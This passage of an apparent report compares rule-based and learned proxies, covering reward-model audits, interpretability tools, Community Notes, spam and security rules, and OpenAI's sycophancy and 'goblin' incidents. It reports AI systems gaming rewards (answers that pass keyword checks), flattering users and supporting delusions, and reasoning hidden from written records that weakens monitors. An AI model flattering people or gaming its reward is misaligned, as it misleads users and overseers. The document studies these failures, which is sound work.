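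Some gaps are also hard to close with more rules. If a user asks for a poem that contains the word "river" three times, a program can count the word, but "river river river" passes, and no short list of conditions defines a poem. Developers sometimes add a learned judge to catch such answers. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) notes that adding a judge takes extra memory and computing power throughout training.

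How a developer combines the two also matters. Huang and colleagues' hybrid accepted an answer if either the rules or the judge did, which recovered correct answers that the rules had rejected but also let through wrong ones that the judge missed. For the poem, a developer would want to accept an answer only if it contains the word three times and satisfies the judge. That would stop answers that fool only one of the checks, but it would reject a good poem whenever either check made a mistake.

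## What an audit can show

People can check a proxy by reading its rule, asking for an explanation of one decision, or measuring its effects from outside. All three are called audits, but each shows something different.

An auditor who reads a bank's rule for scoring loan applications, for example, needs the formula and the weights, and has to be able to follow them. Reading the rule can show, before anyone applies, that the score penalizes people who move often, but not how many applicants this affects or whether people who move often really default more.

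To explain one decision, the auditor needs the applicant's data and a way to work out what each item contributed, such as the debugging window Google's engineers use. An explanation like "Two late payments lowered your score by 40 points" helps an applicant correct an error or appeal. But a bank could explain every rejection accurately and still turn down twice as many qualified women as qualified men.

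The auditor can measure effects without access to the rule. They could compare rejections across groups, or submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex, much as HateCheck compared sentences that differed only in the group named. These methods can miss any effect the auditor didn't think to measure, and they don't identify the part of the rule responsible. The results may also no longer hold once the bank updates its model.

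### Rudin's case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that when a wrong decision can badly hurt someone, organizations should use models that people can read instead of trying to explain ones they can't.

People often explain an unreadable model by fitting a simpler one to its outputs. Rudin points out that the simpler model must sometimes be wrong, because if it always matched the original, nobody would need the original. A simpler model that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong about one decision in ten.

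Even an explanation that matches a model's outputs may rely on different inputs than the model does. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica fitted a model to COMPAS scores, found that its model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race, since it could produce the same pattern through age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. This is a good objection to ProPublica's account of how the score works, but it doesn't settle whether the score treats people fairly, because a score can harm one racial group even if race isn't an input.

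COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. Rudin reports that three rules work about as well on data from Broward County, Florida. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and for anyone with more than three. A shorter form also reduces the chance of clerical mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, the chance of at least one error among 130 entries is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or 73%. With three entries it is 3%.

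A program found the three rules by looking for the list that minimizes

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules,

where λ is the accuracy a designer would give up to have one rule fewer. If λ is 0.01, the program adds a fourth rule only if it corrects at least 1% of cases. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin thinks people could read it if its owner published it. So here the learned proxy is the readable one, and the hand-built proxy is a trade secret.

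Rudin also argues that simple models should often do this well. Limited data can't single out one best model, so many models that make different predictions may be almost equally accurate. If this group, which Rudin calls the Rashomon set, is large and varied, it probably contains at least one model simple enough to read. Rudin offers this as a theory, but there is some evidence for it. Different algorithms often perform about equally on the same data, and in a 2018 competition on predicting credit defaults, readable models did as well as unreadable ones. Finding the simple model can still take a lot of computing and expert time. Rudin suggests that regulators could ban unreadable models from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate readable one exists.

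All this works best for data that comes in meaningful columns, such as age or number of arrests, and Rudin makes the claim about accuracy mainly for such data. A single pixel means almost nothing, so a short list of pixels can't identify a bird. For images, Rudin describes neural networks that match parts of a picture to parts of training examples, such as a bird's throat to a typical sparrow's throat. These networks are roughly as accurate as the ones they are based on. A user can see which parts the network matched, but its measure of similarity is still learned.

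Text has a similar problem, because the meaning of a word depends on the words around it. In the Reddit experiments described earlier, readable tables of phrases predicted moderators' decisions reasonably well, but BERT did better. Nobody has found a short list of features that captures whether an explanation is clear. Rudin's argument is therefore much stronger for credit scores than for reward models.

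### Seeing the weights and missing the mistake

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) used four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online to test whether people who can see how a model works catch more of its mistakes.

In the first, 1,250 participants estimated the prices of apartments in New York City. Most had help from a model that used either two features (bathrooms and square footage) or eight. Some saw the model's weights, while others saw only its predictions. The researchers chose apartments for which the two models gave the same rounded prediction, so for nearly all the apartments, only the display differed between groups.

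Participants who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box followed that model's. Participants in general would have been more accurate if they had accepted the predictions.

The most important test was an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its estimate was far too high. Participants who could see the bathroom weight could have spotted the problem, but they corrected the estimate less than participants who couldn't see it. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical US levels, gave the same result.

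Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the weights overloaded people with information. In the first two experiments, the people who saw all eight weights were the worst at both predicting the model's output and pricing ordinary apartments. In the third, participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and those who could see the weights corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a message pointing out that the apartment was unusual, and for them the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost disappeared.

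The participants were members of the public, paid a few dollars to price a series of apartments. An engineer looking for a fault has more time and a different task, and a flat $350,000 per bathroom is the kind of number an engineer would question. So the experiments don't refute Google's argument that readable signals are easier to debug, but they are evidence against the idea that a company can publish its weights and rely on users to catch the errors. A short warning about an unusual case seems to help users more than seeing the weights does.

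### Formulas too long to follow

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) gave 1,000 people models that researchers usually consider readable. Participants had to work out a model's output by hand, or say how the output would change if an input changed. Their accuracy fell as the number of operations in the calculation rose.

A long sum can still be manageable to audit if its terms are independent. If a spam filter deducts two points per link, an engineer can check that term without looking at any other. That is no longer possible when the terms interact. Suppose the filter doubles the deduction for accounts less than a week old, waives it for links to news sites, and caps the total deduction at ten points. The filter may now deduct anywhere from zero to four points for one more link, depending on who posted it, where it leads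 and what else is in the comment.

The number of possible interactions grows quickly with the number of signals. A formula with 100 signals has 4,950 pairs that might interact, and 20 yes-or-no signals can occur in more than a million combinations. Nobody can think through all of them, so engineers find out what a change will do by running it on test data, as they would with a neural network.

Weights can also mislead when inputs are correlated. If long comments usually contain many links, a regression may split the penalty between length and links almost arbitrarily, so a tiny weight on links would not mean that links are harmless.

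A long formula made of separate terms still has one advantage over a neural network. When a test turns up a strange result, someone can trace it to the term responsible.

### Searching a reward model's vocabulary

A reward model has billions of weights and no named terms, so auditors have had to find other ways to examine it. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method described earlier, in which a reward model scores every token (word or word fragment) in its vocabulary as an answer to a question about "the greatest thing ever". The ten models tested had vocabularies of about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens, few enough to score and sort them all.

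Two reward models from the same developer ranked answers very differently. The one built on Google's Gemma gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words about violence, while the one built on Meta's Llama gave them mostly to fragments of computer code. But the Llama-based model's second-lowest answer was "homosexuals". The researchers suspect that words for minority groups appear mainly in the bad training examples, as with toxicity classifiers. A low score in this test is a good reason for a developer to check whether a reward model would penalize a sensible paragraph about gay people, but it doesn't prove that the model would.

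The search also turned up a general preference for common words. A high score for "best thing ever" didn't always mean a low score for "worst thing ever", since noncommittal answers such as "depends" scored high on both.

An exhaustive search is possible only for very short answers. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows more than 16 billion two-token answers, and real answers are hundreds of tokens long. For longer answers, the researchers used an optimization method that searches for high-scoring answers without trying them all, so it may miss the worst cases.

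In their 2026 work on inherited values, Christian and colleagues looked for the source of the differences and found the same contrast between "love" and "freedom" in the word probabilities of the Gemma and Llama language models, before any reward training. To choose a measure for this comparison, they first trained a version of Gemma to favor ten words about authority, then checked which measure recovered those words best. Planting a known preference in a model is a good way to test whether an audit works.

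### Extracting features and naming traits

Another approach looks inside the network. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses a model's internal activity as a small number of active features chosen from a very large set. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognizable thing. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of such features:

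reward = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + …

Here z is how active a feature is in a given answer and w is its learned weight. The larger version has about 65,000 features, of which at most 192 are active for any one answer. A feature for harmful advice has a negative weight, and one for calculations and programming has a positive weight. Multiplying the weight of one safety feature raised the scores of good answers to safety questions and hardly changed other scores.

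This readability didn't seem to reduce accuracy. The model scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for a conventional reward model built on a similar Llama model.

The weak point is the feature labels. There are too many features for people to interpret by hand, so Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o describe each one from examples of text that activated it. One feature, labeled "Ethical considerations", was also active for the stock closing line "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask", so its positive weight might partly reward a polite ending. *SAFER* (2025) applies the same kind of tool to an existing reward model to find safety-related features. It also tests those features by using them to corrupt or clean the preference data, which is better evidence than a plausible label.

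*Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (Nagilla, Manta and Jameson, 2026) reports features that clearly separated a model's high-reward reasoning from its low-reward reasoning. Further tests showed that these features mostly tracked whether the model had finished its answer, so the natural label, "good reasoning", would have been far off. Among the high-reward examples, 99% ended with a boxed final answer, compared with 69% of the low-reward ones.

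*RewardExplainer* (2026) trains an explainer model to describe in words what a reward model responds to, based on how the scores change when answers change. Developers can then build training data to correct the suspected biases. Rudin's objection still applies, since the explainer is a second model that can be wrong about the first, but here someone can test an explanation by editing an answer and scoring it again.

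A developer can avoid the labeling problem by naming the traits first. *From Constitutions to Control* derives 329 traits from Anthropic's constitution for Claude and uses a weighted sum of 89 of them as the reward. It defines each trait so that a higher score always means more of it, which makes overly harsh feedback and overly soft feedback separate traits with separate weights. A language model scores sycophancy by comparing the original answer with new answers to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed.

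After finding that the fitted reward favored sycophancy, the researchers changed it to penalize sycophancy. Models trained on the corrected reward were much less swayed by users' opinions, even on topics left out of training. In another test, which used preference labels with a gender bias, ordinary reward models largely reproduced the bias, while the weighted sum reproduced much less of it.

But a language model still has to score every trait, and nobody can see how it decides that feedback is too harsh. X's feed likewise combines unreadable inputs in a readable sum. The trait scores could also introduce an unwanted preference that matches none of the named traits. For example, Fein and colleagues found that reward models favor the writing styles of particular language models, a preference that a list of traits could easily omit.

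### Explaining a whole network

Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to understand neural networks completely by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts work together. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that the team now focuses on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering by Google DeepMind's team.

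Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a method for translating a network's internal activity into sentences. When Claude completes a couplet, for instance, the sentences describe possible rhymes before Claude has written them. Trained researchers had to interpret the output of earlier tools, including sparse autoencoders.

Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defense. A description can be wrong, and fluent wording may make the error harder to notice. This research is about language models in general, but most reward models are language models with a different final step, so a full account of how a reward model produces its scores is probably just as far off.

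Lindsey gives another reason to examine a model's internals. More capable models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, so their written reasoning is a less complete record. When a judge explains its verdict, the explanation may therefore leave out what decided the score.

### Community Notes

Community Notes, X's system for adding context to misleading posts, is a learned proxy that outsiders can audit unusually well. Volunteers write notes, and other volunteers rate them as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X publishes the scoring code along with the notes and ratings. According to its documentation, the core model predicts each rating as

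rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ.

The number μ is a baseline for all ratings, and iᵤ is how generous a rater is. The term fᵤ is the rater's viewpoint, and fₙ is how strongly the note appeals to one viewpoint over the other. The remaining term, iₙ, is the note's helpfulness after allowing for viewpoint. X shows a note as helpful if iₙ is at least 0.40.

The program estimates all these values together from the ratings, without labels for which raters are on the left or the right. It picks the values that best reproduce the ratings, with a penalty for large values. The penalty is five times heavier on the i terms than on the f terms, so the program attributes ratings to viewpoint where it can.

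Suppose μ is 0.3, every rater is equally generous (iᵤ = 0), and every rater's viewpoint is either +1 or −1. Ninety people on the +1 side rate note A helpful, and ten on the −1 side rate it unhelpful. If we ignore the penalties, iₙ = 0.2 and fₙ = 0.5 fit these ratings, because 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0. Each side gives note B an average rating of 0.8, so its iₙ is 0.5 and its fₙ is 0. X shows note B but not note A, even though note A has a higher average rating (0.9).

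Someone can read this rule in a few minutes, and anyone with enough computing power can download the data and rerun the scoring. People chose the threshold and can change it. The system is readable because the formula is small, even though a program learned every value in it. The full code adds more models and checks around this core.

Explaining a single note's score is harder than it looks from the formula. The program estimates the scores and the raters' viewpoints together, so a note's score can change when people rate other notes and those ratings shift the viewpoint estimates. Reading the code also wouldn't show whether the notes are true. If people on both sides believe the same false claim, a note repeating it could pass.

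### An experiment on X's feed

Ekaterina Zhuravskaya and colleagues studied how X's feed affects people's politics in a 2023 experiment that randomly assigned 4,965 active US users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Participants answered surveys before and after, and a browser extension recorded what appeared in their feeds. Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) summarizes the experiment.

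Compared with users on the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm used X more, adopted more conservative policy priorities, and were more likely to follow conservative activists. Switching from the algorithm to the chronological feed had little effect on people's views or whom they followed. One likely reason is that people keep following the accounts they found through the algorithm, so those accounts still appear in the chronological feed.

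This asymmetry matters when designing an audit. Earlier experiments, including a large one with Meta, switched the algorithm off and found little change in political attitudes. These results don't rule out a political effect, because the algorithm may already have had one before the experiments began.

The recorded feeds showed that the algorithm promoted conservative and activist posts and demoted traditional news outlets. Nobody could have inferred this from the weights Twitter published the same year, because they applied to actions such as likes and replies, not to political content. But the experiment can't show whether the shift came from the weights, the prediction model or the posts available at the time. It also measured a ranker that X has since replaced, so auditing the current feed would require a new experiment.

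### What Article 27 requires

European law concentrates on disclosing the rule. Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms, except small companies, to explain the "main parameters" of their recommender systems in plain language in their terms and conditions. The explanation must include at least which criteria matter most in deciding what a user sees, why some parameters matter more than others, and any options users have for changing them. If a platform offers several versions of a feed, users must be able to switch between them at any time, directly from the part of the site where the feed appears.

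The article doesn't require platforms to publish weights, code or training data, to explain why a particular post appeared, or to measure how their feeds affect users. A platform could probably comply by stating that it favors posts a user is likely to reply to, because replies show interest. That statement would reveal far less than X released in August 2026, and nobody could use it to repeat the comparison between the photo and the argument. A separate provision, Article 40, lets approved researchers request data from the largest platforms to study risks to society. Zhuravskaya and colleagues didn't need X's cooperation, because they recruited their own participants and recorded the feeds themselves.

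## The cost of keeping each kind of proxy up to date

An audit describes a proxy at one moment, but the proxy and the world around it keep changing. Maintaining a proxy means noticing a change, deciding on a correction, making it, and checking that nothing else broke. Spam filtering is a good case for comparing this work for hand-built and learned proxies, because spammers constantly change their messages and engineers have tried both kinds of filter.

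Suppose spammers switch from fake lottery prizes to fake parcel notices. The people running the filter then have this to do:

| Step | Rule set | Learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Read the spam that gets through | Read it, or count users' spam reports |
| Deciding | Find something the fake notices share and real ones lack | Label examples of fake and real notices |
| Correcting | Write a rule and choose its score | Retrain the model |
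| Checking | Look at the mail the new rule catches | Retest everything, since any message's score may have changed |

### Paul Graham's filter

The programmer Paul Graham built both kinds of proxy to filter spam. In *A Plan for Spam* (2002), he describes spending about six months writing software that looked for individual features of spam. At first, progress was easy, and looking for the word "click" caught 79.7% of his spam with 1.2% false positives. But the last few percent of spam was very hard to catch, and stricter rules flagged more legitimate mail.

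Graham then tried counting words in about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones. If a word occurs b times in B spam messages and g times in G legitimate ones, its spam probability is

p = (b/B) / (b/B + 2g/G).

Graham doubled the count of each word's appearances in legitimate mail to make the filter less likely to block that mail, and kept each word's spam probability between 0.01 and 0.99. In an example from one of his later essays, "cash" occurs in 200 of 1,000 spam messages and 3 of 500 others. Its spam probability is 0.971 without the doubling and 0.943 with it.

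To judge a new message, the filter takes the fifteen words whose probabilities are furthest from 0.5 and combines them:

P(spam) = p₁p₂…p₁₅ / (p₁p₂…p₁₅ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₁₅)).

One message that Graham works through contained words with high spam probabilities: "madam", "promotion" and "republic" (0.99 each), "enter" (0.91), "quality" (0.89), "investment" (0.86) and "valuable" (0.82). It also contained words with low ones: "shortest" and "mandatory" (0.05 each), "standardization" (0.07), "sorry" (0.08), "supported" and "people's" (0.09 each), "organization" (0.12) and "very" (0.15).

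The calculation is easier to follow in odds. A word with spam probability p multiplies the odds of spam by p/(1 − p), so "madam" multiplies them by 99 and "shortest" divides them by about 20. Together, the spam words multiply the odds by 2.2 billion and the innocent ones divide them by 237 million. The resulting odds are 9.3 to 1, a probability of 0.9027. Graham's threshold was 0.9, so the filter barely caught the message.

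The filter missed fewer than 5 in 1,000 spam messages and had no false positives. These figures are for one programmer's mail, and the filter was trained on his earlier mail. Graham gives no comparable figures for his finished rules. The results are good evidence that the filter worked, but weaker evidence of how much better it was than the rules.

A statistical spam filter takes less work to keep up to date than hand-written rules. Graham had read thousands of spam messages to find features for his rules, and he called the work demoralizing. For the statistical filter, he proposed giving users two delete buttons, one for ordinary mail and one for spam, so that deleting mail would also label the training data. Suppose "madam" has occurred 40 times in 4,000 spam messages and never in legitimate mail. If a user's bank then sends ten letters that begin "Dear Sir or Madam", the word's spam probability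 falls from 0.99 to about 0.67 without anyone editing a rule. The filter also adapted when spammers put a zero in an obscene word to get past simple filters, and the altered word became stronger evidence of spam than the original.

Graham still set the doubling, the limits of 0.01 and 0.99, and the probability of 0.4 for unfamiliar words by hand, through trial and error.

### SpamAssassin's written rules and fitted scores

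In SpamAssassin, a free spam filter that volunteers still maintain, people write the rules, each of which tests for something specific, such as a suspicious phrase. A program then sets how many points each rule is worth, and the filter adds up the points.

Computing the scores soon took much less time. Apache SpamAssassin used a genetic algorithm, which improves a set of scores through repeated small variations, in versions up to 3.0.0. It then switched to a perceptron, a single artificial neuron whose weights become the scores. According to the project, this cut the calculation from several hours on a powerful machine to about 15 seconds of processor time.

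But refitting the scores still took a lot of work. Apache SpamAssassin's *Rescore Mass-Check*, which describes the procedure for version 3.1.0, calls it "labour-intensive" and says the project therefore did it infrequently. About 15 volunteers sorted roughly a million messages by hand and ran every rule on them. The project allowed at least a week for this if possible, and developers then voted on the new scores. Most of the work was labeling and checking, which a faster algorithm did not reduce.

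The Apache SpamAssassin project later automated much of the routine work. Its *Rule Promotion and the sa-update Backend* describes a nightly program that uses the previous day's accuracy figures to choose which rules to publish, and abandons the update if the rule set fails a consistency check. People still write rules for new kinds of spam. In July 2025, for example, a developer added detection of some recently observed phishing messages.

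Automation adds things that can break. In April 2026, a scheduling problem left the project with only 66,682 legitimate messages for one of its scoring runs, which required 100,000. Hardin explains in *Masscheck Rescore Failure Analysis and Proposed Fix* that the script then stopped without trying the other run. No rule updates went out, including hand-written corrections that didn't depend on the missing mail. The proposed fix was to keep the old scores for whichever run failed and publish the rest.

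### Hidden costs of learned systems

Technical debt is work that programmers put off to build something quickly and have to do later. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) argued from experience at Google that learned systems accumulate this debt in ways that ordinary software doesn't.

One is entanglement, which they sum up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Suppose a filter's link counter misses half of all links, and the model has learned to add two points per counted link. A newsletter with six links gets 3 × 2 = 6 points. If another team then fixes the counter, the same newsletter gets 12 points and goes to spam. Hand-set weights would go wrong in the same way, but an engineer could halve the weight on links. Retraining a model may shift its other weights too, so engineers have to test the whole filter again.

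Graham's spam filter largely avoids entanglement because it calculates each word's probability from that word's own counts, so correcting the probability for "madam" doesn't change the one for "cash". Entanglement therefore comes from fitting many weights together, and a learned proxy can be designed to have less of it.

Learned systems also depend on data in ways that are hard to trace. A compiler can list which parts of a program use a piece of code, but similar tools for data are much rarer. Sculley and colleagues describe a store that changes its product numbers and gives its model both the old and new ones. A year later, someone deletes the code that records the old numbers, not knowing that the model still relies on them for some products.

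A model can also influence the data it will later learn from. A spam filter hides the mail it blocks, so users rarely see its mistakes and mostly label mail that it let through. *Rules of Machine Learning*, Google's guide for engineers by Zinkevich, suggests letting a random 1% of mail skip the filter and training on that mail. A filter that blocks 75% of spam would still block about 74%, so users would see a little more spam in exchange for cleaner data.

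Such loops are harder to find when they run through two separate systems. If one model chooses the products on a web page and another chooses the reviews, improving either can change what people click on and so change the other's training data. The other model's engineers may not know why its behavior changed.

Thresholds add to the work because a threshold set by hand may be wrong after the model is retrained. A company with dozens of models may have to reset many thresholds, although a program can do this using labeled test data.

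Sculley and colleagues argue convincingly that these costs exist, but they don't measure them, and they say that technical debt has no strict metric. They also compare learned systems with ordinary software, not with a rule set that does the same job. Some of their examples would apply to both learned systems and rule sets. For example, the trading firm Knight Capital lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because of obsolete experimental code, which can build up in any large program.

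### When a heuristic becomes too complex

Zinkevich appears to reach the opposite conclusion. He advises engineers with little data to start with a simple heuristic, such as blocking anyone who has sent spam before, and estimates that it will provide about half the benefit they expect from machine learning. But he warns that "a complex heuristic is unmaintainable" and says that engineers will find a learned model easier to update once they have data and a clear aim.

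The two positions are compatible, because a learned model can take a lot of work to maintain and still take less than several thousand interacting rules. Zinkevich doesn't say how many rules are too many, but once engineers have to test every change to see what it does, they are doing much of the checking a learned model requires and still have to write every correction by hand.

Engineers can keep their rules when they move to a learned model. Zinkevich suggests applying a very reliable rule, such as a list of blocked senders, before the model, and giving the model the scores from other rules as inputs. This keeps what the engineers had learned, but they then have to maintain both the rules and the model.

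How often a model needs retraining depends on its job. Zinkevich says that a spam filter needs updating at least daily, while Google Play's search model could go somewhat longer, though the lack of updates could do harm in under a month. Neglect can be hard to notice because a model adjusts to bad data and gets worse gradually. Refreshing a Google Play data table that nobody had updated for six months raised the app install rate by 2%.

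All this evidence comes from engineers' own accounts, and they disagree. Google's search team spent years building signals by hand, while X says that removing hand-engineered features simplified its data pipelines. A proper comparison would record the hours two teams spend keeping a rule set and a learned model equally accurate on the same mail. Neither Google document contains such a comparison, and Graham's account covers one person who changed methods once.

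### Nine years of edits to security rules

There is better data on how often people revise rules. Companies use hand-written rules to search computer logs for signs of an attack, and two large collections, Sigma and Splunk Security Content, are public. In *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories*, Long and Evans (2026) traced the histories of 6,859 of these rules over nine years.

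About 56% of the rules had their logic revised at least once, with a median of two revisions among those. Among rules at least three years old, roughly 30% were edited more than two years after their creation, but about a third had never had their logic changed. A typical rule therefore gets few edits, though it may need more. In a large collection, some rules always need editing.

For between a quarter and a third of all the rules, edits alternated between catching more attacks and raising fewer false alarms. Some rules switched repeatedly, and most of those had not settled by the end of the study. For example, one Splunk rule uses two kinds of event to detect new administrator accounts, and its maintainers kept changing their minds about whether to require both. Retraining a model wouldn't settle this either, because someone still has to decide how many false alarms are acceptable.

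People add exceptions far more often than they remove them. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran U (2026) found in *The Exclusion Ratchet* that maintainers of the Sigma rules added exceptions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. An estimated 86.7% of exceptions were still in force after three years. According to the researchers, no one is responsible for removing them. A false alarm gives someone a reason to add an exception, but the exception then stops the alarms that might have prompted a review.

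An old exception may still be correct, so these figures don't show that 86.7% of exceptions are mistakes. But many are easy to exploit. A program with no special privileges could meet 64.1% of the exceptions that name a file or folder by choosing a suitable filename. Maintainers were no quicker to remove exceptions when the rule was the collection's only protection against a particular attack. Retraining a learned filter on recent mail can remove an outdated exception, provided that the new data include examples that contradict it.

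These studies count edits rather than hours of work, and they cover shared rules, which a company may adjust further for its own network. They therefore can't show how much time a typical security team spends on upkeep.

### Language models that write rules and label data

Language models have made it much cheaper to write a rule. *Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity* (Bertiger, Filar and colleagues, 2025) tests an agent at the email security company Sublime Security. The agent studies one malicious email, writes a rule to catch similar ones, tries the rule on past mail and revises it. For the eleven rules with reported results, running the language model cost between $1.51 and $5.13 per rule.

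The researchers used about 45,000 emails to compare these rules with ones the company's experts had written for the same kinds of attack. In total across rules, the agent's made 740 correct detections and 16 false ones, while the experts' made 3,345 correct and 66 false. About 98% of detections were correct in both cases, but the agent's rules found far less. For one kind of fraud, they found 35 malicious emails and the experts' rule found 1,557.

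The comparison is uneven because the agent saw only one example of each attack, while the experts had a large collection. Sublime was also testing its own product. Still, if each cheap rule covers less, a company will need more of them, and someone may have to revise or remove each one. A person also has to approve each of the agent's rules, and the reported cost doesn't include that time.

Language models can also help remove rules. In *Automatically Generating Rules of Malicious Software Packages via Large Language Model* (2025), a model merges related rules and, when two overlap, deletes the one that covers less. This addresses duplication, but deciding whether an old exception is still needed requires knowledge of the network it was written for.

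For learned proxies, the larger saving probably comes from having models do the labeling. DeepSeek had its own language model compare the answers used to train its helpfulness reward model, which annotators would otherwise have done. Long and Evans used GPT-5 to examine more than 146,000 pairs of rule versions and label the purpose of each change in logic, which would have taken people a very long time.

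Those labels still needed checking. A separate program that compared the rules' structure agreed with 99.8% of GPT-5's logic-change labels for Sigma but only 82.0% for Splunk. Long and Evans found that GPT-5 often mistook changes in how a rule presented its results for changes in what the rule detected. In a small trial, the older models GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini could not reliably make this distinction. A team that labels data this way spends less time labeling, but has to find out where the model makes mistakes, and to do so again when the model or the material changes.

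## How failures come to light

To repair a proxy, someone has to notice that it has failed, find the cause, and fix it without breaking something else. A company can do well at one of these steps and badly at another.

In October 2021, for example, Facebook's engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in the News Feed. Views of posts that Facebook was supposed to demote, because its fact-checkers had found them dubious, had risen by as much as 30%. According to The Verge's *Facebook News Feed bug mistakenly elevates misinformation, Russian state media*, the engineers couldn't find the cause, and the surge faded after a few weeks and then returned several times before they fixed it on March 11, 2022. The cause was an ordinary software bug, which Protocol's *Facebook boosted harmful posts due to 'massive ranking failure' bug* (2022) dates to 2019. The bug apparently did little harm for its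 first two years. Although demoting a post is a simple operation, the engineers had to search a large system for the fault, and it took them five months to find it after the harm was obvious.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI published two explanations within a week. The programmer Simon Willison called the first "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good postmortem, the report engineers write after a service fails (Willison, 2025).

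OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including signals for correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that a sycophantic update to ChatGPT combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. One change added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

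Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI considered it individually. To illustrate, suppose an honest answer earns 0.4 points more reward than a flattering one, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.15 points. Any one change leaves the honest answer ahead by 0.25, and any two leave it ahead by 0.1. With all three, the flattering answer earns 0.05 more, and training makes the model more likely to give it.

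OpenAI then tested the combined update. Offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. But none of those OpenAI used to decide on a launch tracked sycophancy, although its published model guidelines explicitly discourage it. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. The test therefore relied partly on the same kind of evidence as the new reward, so a model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings could be expected to do well on it.

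The only warning came from some expert testers, who said the model's behavior felt slightly off, though OpenAI hadn't explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI chose the favorable numbers over these impressions and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports from users that the model praised almost any idea and even supported delusions. OpenAI, which was monitoring feedback, says the problem was clear by Sunday. That night it reduced the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so the problem could affect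 many people within a few days.

OpenAI fixed the problem quickly because it still had the old model and could restore it without knowing exactly what had gone wrong. The rollback presumably also removed whatever was good about the update. OpenAI first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, then said in an "early assessment" that several changes may have contributed. Establishing the cause more firmly would require retraining the model without the thumbs reward and comparing the two versions.

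### Goblins in ChatGPT

A year later, OpenAI did trace an unwanted habit to a particular reward. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked for them to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, which OpenAI didn't find especially alarming.

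The habit grew much stronger in GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at where the words appeared. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, and the one called "Nerdy" produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. By these figures, it mentioned goblins about 78 times as often per response as ChatGPT did without it. OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers that contained the creature words with answers to the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the answers with creatures higher.

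OpenAI could do this because it had separate scores from each reward, much as Google's engineers can compare two pages signal by signal. The comparison showed which reward was responsible, but not why it favored goblins. It also helped that a computer can count a word more easily than it can find flattery in a million answers.

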